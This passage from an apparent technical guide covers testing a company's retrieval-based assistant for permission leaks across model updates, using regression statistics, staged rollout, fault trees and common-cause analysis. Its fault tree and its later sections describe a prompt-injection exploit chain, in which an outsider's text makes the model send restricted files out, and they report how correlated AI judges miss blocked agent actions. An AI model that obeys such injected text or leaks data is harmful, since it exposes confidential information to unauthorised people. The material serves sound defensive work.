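Replacing the search model requires the same comparison. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced keyword search with newer retrieval models. Keyword search put a relevant passage in the top ten for 306 of 648 financial questions, compared with 462 for the embedding model BGE. BGE succeeded on 184 questions that keyword search had missed, but failed on 28 that keyword search had handled. Moving from one embedding model to its successor may cause fewer new failures, since the change is smaller. Gains like these 184 also need inspection, because a better search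 can find overshared files that nobody had found before.

### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic that compares two versions of a system:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a handover to a person. D is the fraction of requests in a test set whose outcome changed. The test set usually contains far more restricted questions than real traffic does, so D doesn't measure how often outcomes would change in real traffic.

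A change may be an improvement, so D only identifies requests to inspect. Abbas and colleagues also warn that D misses changes within one type of outcome. If a harmless answer and an answer containing the acquisition price both count as "answered", D misses the leak. An access test therefore needs a separate outcome for restricted text.

Suppose both versions fail 10 out of 1,000 requests. The failure rate is 1% before and after the update, so the average shows no change. But if they fail on different requests, the new version has fixed ten and broken ten:

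D = 20 / 1,000 = 2%

All ten newly broken requests could belong to the deal team. The operator should inspect each of the 20 changed requests, using the type of change as a clue to where to look.

| Old version | New version | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Refusal or missing fact | Whether the right chunk reached the prompt. If it did, the model withheld the fact; if not, the search changed. |
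| No restricted text | Restricted text in the prompt or answer | Which permission check should have stopped it |
| Restricted text | No restricted text | Whether the fault is still there and the new model merely avoids it |
| Reply that the code can interpret | Reply that it can't | Whether the code withholds the passage |

A paired test can show whether the new version is worse overall. Suppose it fixes 4 requests and breaks 16. McNemar's exact test ignores the unchanged requests and treats each changed one as a coin toss, because two equally reliable versions would be equally likely to fix or break it. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

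p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four fixes among 20 changes. A result this uneven would be unusual if the versions were equally reliable, so the new version is probably worse on this kind of request. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, so sixteen rewordings of one question would be much weaker evidence.

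### Why one leak can stop a release

McNemar's test is a poor guide to rare leaks. If the new version leaks once and nothing else changes, p is 1. Even with five new leaks and no fixes, p is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

But an access gate has to keep out every forbidden chunk, not just do better than its predecessor on average. If a tester finds restricted text in the prompt and confirms that the user had no right to it, the gate has failed, regardless of the p-value. Abbas and colleagues treat limits on severe disclosures as requirements that a system must meet before anyone weighs its benefits, so better answers elsewhere can't make up for revealing the acquisition price.

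The best objection to stopping a release over a leak is that the old version may leak more. If the old version leaks on three requests and the new one on only one, stopping the release keeps the worse version in use. The leak still justifies stopping the release, but the operator should then also fix the permission check or remove the affected documents from both versions.

### Random differences between runs

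The same model can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Chauvin and colleagues explain that servers process requests in batches, and that the other requests in a batch can slightly change the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

The operator should first run the old version twice on the same requests and compare the results. If those two runs differ on 15 out of 1,000 requests, and the old and new versions differ on 20, most of those 20 differences may be due to chance. Repeating each request, perhaps five times per version, makes it easier to judge whether differences are due to chance. For most outcomes, the tester can compare the most common result from each version.

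Leaks need a stricter rule because one bad answer can reveal a secret. Any run that exposes restricted text should count as a leak, even if the other four runs are clean. Five runs can still miss a leak. If a request leaks 10% of the time, all five runs will be clean about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

### What studies of updates have found

None of the main studies of model updates tested access permissions, but they do show how individual results change between versions.

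*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that each organisation write a production contract, a set of measurable requirements that a model must meet before release. The tests are grouped by risk so that a good overall score can't hide a serious failure in one group. One example requires perfect formatting, no security violations and a pass rate above 95% for database code.

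One study tested seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output. The researchers ran each prompt by hand three to five times. Authentication and SQL functions remained stable, but structured output changed more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra metadata, and a change like that can break code that parses a filter's reply.

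One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect the provider made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, random variation would explain the failure equally well. The researchers also chose their pass thresholds by intuition, so the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of how often updates cause regressions.

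An operator would save work if they could predict which requests an update will break and test only those. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested this idea on six updates of open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for answers that were right before the update and wrong afterwards on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

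The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions. Measures of how far the two versions' probabilities differed helped more often on harder mathematics and on programming, but no signal worked best on every task. Confidence became much less useful when the researchers didn't know in advance which of the old model's answers were right. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the score for confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

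Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Of the three cases they discuss in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Larger models might be more predictable, but many hosted services don't expose the internal values needed to compute these signals. Running the whole test set is safer for an access test.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab studied a task closer to a filter model's in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026). Keeping the prompt fixed, they asked successive models to grade how relevant a passage was to a question and compared the grades with human ones. They counted a regression when the earlier model matched the human grade and the later one didn't. The table shows results for the simpler of their two prompts.

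| Change | Regressions |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |

These percentages fit the accuracy figures from Yu and colleagues only as shares of all grades, although the paper describes them as shares of the earlier model's correct grades. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 56–60% of the time, so GPT-5 Mini gave the wrong grade in nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. The regression rate for the same update was 11.5% with a prompt that broke the judgement into detailed questions, so the prompt and the model need testing together.

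Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 broke more than three times as many grades as the upgrade had. The difference between the two rates, 15.1 percentage points, is about equal to the accuracy gained in the upgrade and lost in going back. Reversing any upgrade that improves accuracy will break more answers than the upgrade did, so an operator who goes back because of a leak should expect complaints about answers that had improved.

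### Gradual release and a way back

An update that passes these tests can go to a small share of users. At the invented company, 5% of staff is 100 people, who ask about 500 questions a day. The operator should assign the new version by person rather than by question, so that nobody switches models mid-conversation. A random 5% would miss a six-person deal team entirely about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so the operator should add one or two of the team's members.

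During this stage, the operator watches refusals, errors, searches per question and any forbidden chunks in prompts. This should reveal common problems that the test set missed, but it is much less useful for rare ones. A leak that occurs once in 10,000 questions would appear about once every 20 days.

Splitting users between the old and new versions of an embedding model works only if each group has a complete index. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* found that an index with half its vectors from each of two versions of the same model lost nearly 60% of the upgrade's gain. The operator should build a second index and send permission changes to both until the old one is removed.

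The operator should also test the rollback procedure before release. A rollback should restore the old model together with its prompts, thresholds and reply-handling code, since any of these may fail with the wrong version of the model. It must not restore old permissions. After rolling back because of a leak, the operator should clear cached answers and start new conversations, because the cache and the old conversations may still contain the leaked text.

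The provider eventually retires the old version, and the fallback then has to be a different model that has passed the same tests. Badagi and colleagues put a typical model's life at 12 to 18 months after general release. Tursio had a year's notice of retirement for GPT-4-32k but three months for GPT-4.5-preview. Its first migration took a couple of months, which would have used up most of the shorter notice period. With an established test set, a migration now takes a couple of weeks.

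### What a daily test can catch

Pinning doesn't prevent every change on the provider's side, so the operator should also run the fixed set every day. A daily test can catch a new tendency to refuse, a changed reply format or a leak on a request in the set, but it can't catch leaks on other requests and may miss a fault that lasts only a few hours. If a change happened at a random time, the next test would be half a day away on average, and the system would handle about 5,000 of the company's questions before then.

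A simpler test can check for any change in the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses short prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely, so even a small change to the model tends to alter the reply. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

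Hourly checks of this kind would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year at the prices of the inexpensive models in that study. They can trigger the full test within an hour or so, but they don't show whether access behaviour has changed.

Some faults affect only part of the traffic. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A test of 200 requests at the peak would have included about 32 affected ones. But about 84% of reruns would have reached a healthy server, so a tester who dismissed every failure that passed on a second try would have discarded most of the evidence.

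The tests are fairly cheap to run. Comparing two versions on 200 requests, with five runs each, takes 2,000 questions. This would cost about $60 at Tursio's average of 6,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per question and the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues use. Running each request once a day on the current version would cost about $6 a day. The staff time needed to inspect changed outcomes and keep the test set current costs more. Code can do some of this work by searching prompts and answers for the planted facts.

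If a leak gets past the tests, the operator should add the request that caused it to the test set and confirm that the new test fails before deploying the repair. Otherwise, a later pass might only mean that the test can't detect the leak.

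## Judging the combined risk of a leak

Testing the code, the permissions and the model separately doesn't give the overall risk of a leak, because some faults cause a leak alone and others only in combination. Engineers handle this with a fault tree, a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to its possible causes. The method came from American missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set it out for the US nuclear regulator in *Fault Tree Handbook*, and Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) updated it for NASA in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*.

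### Reading a fault tree

The analyst writes down the unwanted event (the top event), then its immediate causes below it, then the immediate causes of those, and continues until each remaining fault is simple enough to test or estimate. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend small steps because an analyst who jumps to the suspected root cause may miss other causes. For example, if no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The analyst writes down these two causes before considering whether the water company has turned off the supply.

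Under an OR branch, any one of the causes is enough. Under an AND branch, all of them have to occur. (Engineers call these branches gates, but they have nothing to do with access gates.) If two independent causes have probabilities a and b, the branches have these probabilities:

OR: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), or roughly a + b when both are small  
AND: a × b

Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two valves on one pipe. Water gets through by mistake only if both valves let it pass, but one valve stuck shut is enough to stop the flow. Two permission checks in a row work the same way. If each wrongly withholds 1% of permitted chunks, for unrelated reasons, together they withhold about 2%.

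### A tree for the acquisition file

Suppose the invented company protects the acquisition file with a pre-filter in the index and a live permission check before the system fetches any text. The tree might look like this:

```
TOP EVENT: Text from the acquisition file enters the model's input for
someone outside the deal team, or leaves the system for such a person

OR
  1. A route to the model skips both checks              (code error)
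  2. SharePoint itself lists too many readers            (drift)
  3. Both checks pass a forbidden chunk                  (code error, drift)
     AND
       - Pre-filter: a bug OR an out-of-date list
       - Live check: a timeout that fails open OR an old cached decision
  4. The model searches with rights the user lacks       (model update)
     AND
       - A search tool runs under the service account
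       - The new model chooses that tool
  5. A deal-team member's session sends the text out     (exploit chain)
     AND
       - A stranger's text enters the conversation
       - The model obeys it
       - The acquisition file is in the same conversation
       - An output channel is open
```

The wording of the top event determines which faults the tree covers. This tree doesn't cover faults like CW1226324, in which Copilot processed excluded emails for people who were allowed to read them. Those need another tree, with "the assistant processes an excluded file" as the top event.

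The next step is to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of faults that produce the top event. This tree has two single faults (1 and 2), five pairs (four under 3 and one under 4) and one set of four. Only three of the four events in the exploit chain are faults, because a deal-team lawyer opening the acquisition file is normal use.

### How much a second check helps

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the pre-filter lets a forbidden chunk through on one question in 1,000, and the live check misses one in 100 of the chunks it should stop. If the failures are independent, the leak rate is

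1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

At 10,000 questions a day, this is one leak every ten days.

Now suppose that 10% of the pre-filter's failures have a cause that also disables the live check. In the other 90%, the live check still misses one in 100:

1/1,000 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 10.9 in 100,000

The company now has about one leak a day. A single fault that disables several safeguards is called a common-cause failure, and engineers call the 10% the beta factor. The leak rate depends heavily on the beta factor.

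| Pre-filter failures that also disable the live check | Leaks per 100,000 questions | At 10,000 questions a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | One every ten days |
| 1% | 2.0 | One every five days |
| 10% | 10.9 | About one a day |
| 50% | 50.5 | About five a day |

If 10% of failures have a shared cause, making the live check perfect in every other case would only reduce the rate from 10.9 to 10, while halving the shared fraction would reduce it to about 6. Shared causes matter even more when there are more safeguards. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a system with three backup parts, each of which fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three parts fail together once in a billion times. If 1% of failures have a shared cause, they fail together once in 100,000 times, which is 10,000 times as often.

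The two checks also cover only one branch of the tree. If someone adds a route that skips both, and one question in 10,000 retrieves restricted text through it, the company has another leak a day, however good the checks are.

### Faults that disable both checks

A shared label is probably the most common problem. If someone labels the acquisition file as public and both checks read that label, both let the file through. This fault should have the same name wherever it appears in the fault tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that giving it two names makes one failure look like two. If the label is wrong one time in 1,000, an analyst who uses two names will calculate a risk of one in a million. A live check against SharePoint removes only the errors in the index's copy of the label.

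Both checks also usually get the user's groups from the same identity service. If an administrator accidentally adds the sales department to the deal-team group, both checks will give sales staff the deal team's access. Running two directories for the whole company would be excessive, but for one file with six readers, the company could keep a separate list of their user IDs for one of the checks. Someone with a reader's stolen password would still pass both.

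Both checks can also have the same hidden bug, for example when they use the same library to read group names. The US nuclear regulator, NRC (2024), warns that design defects can go undetected in testing and later cause redundant parts of a safety system to fail together.

A company may use one model both to write answers and to check them. An update to that model then changes both jobs, and a malicious document that fools it in one job may fool it in the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which the question and answer classifiers may both misinterpret.

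*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often such checks fail together. The test included 560 AI agent actions that should have been blocked. Two model judges from the same company each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

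Combining a judge with ordinary code worked much better. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and the rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share of cases that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates. The two judges together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent checks, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to about 2. The company's two checks would be equivalent to about 1.6 if they shared 10% of failures. Using a judge from a different company made little difference.

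Yang tested actions rather than retrieved text, and found no clear link between the rules and the judges in the data, but could not establish that they were independent. Independence would not be enough on its own either. The rules missed 53% of a collection of cloud and infrastructure actions that their developers hadn't targeted. Adding a pack of cloud rules cut the rules' own overall misses by 20%, but any three of the four judges would already have stopped everything the pack newly caught. A company should therefore test its checks together and measure how much each one adds.

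### Where probabilities mislead

These calculations treat failures as accidents, but an attacker deliberately searches for questions that make the controls fail. The adaptive attacker who got past the copying filter tested by Liu and colleagues recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% after three. Three unrelated attempts, each recovering 3.3%, would have recovered about 10%.

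Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how this can lead to a bad decision. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. The defender can protect one target heavily or both lightly. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender protects only B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A the 40% of the time it wouldn't. Protecting both targets lightly then saves an average of 576,000 lives, against 540,000 for protecting B alone. Someone attacking a widely sold assistant can do similar research by practising on their own subscription.

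The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) argues that analysts can't simply multiply the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds, because attackers choose weak targets. Some experts accepted fixed probabilities for narrowly defined scenarios, while others preferred game theory, which wasn't yet practical for problems of realistic size.

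A simple alternative for an access gate is to treat everything the attacker controls as certain and see which faults are still necessary. An attacker can email the deal team and keep rewording the message until the model obeys it, and the team uses the acquisition file every day. In the exploit chain, this reduces a set of four events to one necessary fault, the open output channel. A rule that keeps strangers' text and restricted files in separate conversations would raise the number of necessary faults to two.

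This approach can make every branch look equally urgent. Brown and Cox suggest considering a range of plausible probabilities and choosing the option with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Their method also helps when nobody knows what fraction of failures the two checks share. If that fraction could be anywhere from zero to 50%, the company should plan for five leaks a day rather than one every ten days.

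Bugs, by contrast, cause systematic failures. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) gives the standard engineering definition, which is a failure related "in a deterministic way" to a cause that only a change to the design, procedures or something similar can remove. A missing check on one folder fits this definition, so its leak rate is weak evidence of how reliable the code is. Once the sales employee finds a question that triggers the leak, it will probably keep working until someone fixes the bug.

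For attacks and bugs, it is more useful to ask which single faults are enough to cause a leak. The analyst can find them by assuming each fault in turn and following the tree upwards. For the acquisition file, they are a route that skips both checks, an overly broad list of readers in SharePoint, and a wrong label or group membership that both checks rely on. If the model's choices are treated as certain, a search tool with the service account's rights is also enough. If the attacker's actions are treated as certain too, an open output channel is enough as well.

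The company should remove these faults or put another barrier behind them before it spends much time estimating probabilities. Estimates are still useful for failed syncs, stale permissions and ordinary timeouts, because the company's own records show how often these happen.

### Using published figures

Most published research isn't good enough to use for filling in the tree. Of the 118 studies in the October 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, 108 (92%) report that their method improved protection, nine report mixed results and one reports worse protection. This doesn't mean a control has a 92% chance of working. Liu and colleagues were highly concerned about how 72 of the studies (61%) treated uncertainty, because they give single figures without confidence intervals, repeated runs or statistical tests.

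The attacks were also mostly weak. Only 11 studies let the attacker ask several questions and learn from the replies, while 51 allowed one question and 25 allowed none. Researchers usually tested their own defences, and Liu and colleagues judged that only one study raised little concern about independence. Many studies used public question collections that contain few secrets. Only 16 considered an attacker who was an authorised user, although an employee looking for files outside their own team is an obvious threat to a company's assistant.

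The audit relies on coders' judgements, and Liu and colleagues sometimes misdescribe individual results, such as Thornton's test of corrupted labels. They rate 95% of the studies well for their choice of comparisons. The literature is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for estimating leak rates. A leak in a published test shows that a design can fail, but finding no leak with a single fixed question is very weak evidence that the design is safe.

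The rates should come from the company's own system. If it logs the chunks that the pre-filter lets through, an audit program can compare them with the permissions in SharePoint and count how many forbidden chunks the live check stopped. At one failure in 1,000 questions, the pre-filter would fail about 300 times a month. If the live check stopped all 300 failures, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 1%. But if all 300 came from the same bug, they would be almost no evidence of how the live check would handle the next bug, which might disable both checks.

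### Detecting each failure and restoring service

After a leak, the company needs to know which path caused it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording the retrieved chunks, the model version and the system prompt version for each request. A silent model update may not show up on a dashboard of response times and errors. In Yang's tests, a different model version from the one requested handled 50 of one judge's 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only sign of the change was the version name returned with each call.

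The detection times below are rough estimates. They assume that every day the company compares prompts with source permissions and runs a fixed set of test questions on the model.

| Path | Trigger | First visible sign | Time to detection | Containment | Evidence for restoring service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | A release adds or changes a route to the model | A chunk in a prompt without a matching access decision | Up to a day; possibly weeks without the comparison | Switch off the route and clear cached answers | A test that fails on the old code passes on the new code, and planted documents behave correctly on every route |
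| Configuration drift | Someone loses access, moves a folder or shares a file too widely | A reader in the index who isn't in SharePoint; for an overshared file, often a surprised employee | One sync interval plus up to a day; possibly years for an overshared file | Withhold the affected files and correct the permissions at the source | A full comparison finds no extra readers, a test revocation takes effect on time, and the file's owner confirms who needs access |
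| Exploit chain | An attacker's text enters a conversation | A request to an unfamiliar outside address | Minutes if the network blocks and reports it; otherwise perhaps only when a researcher does | Close the output channel, and remove the attacker's text from the index, conversations and stored memories | Harmless test addresses receive no requests through any output channel, including delayed ones |
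| Model update | The operator or provider changes the model | New refusals, extra searches or an unfamiliar version name | Up to a day for a change the test set covers; much longer for a rare leak | Disable the affected tool, or return to the last tested model while keeping current permissions | Code now enforces the rule that the model broke, and repeated tests on the exact version in use put no forbidden text in any prompt |
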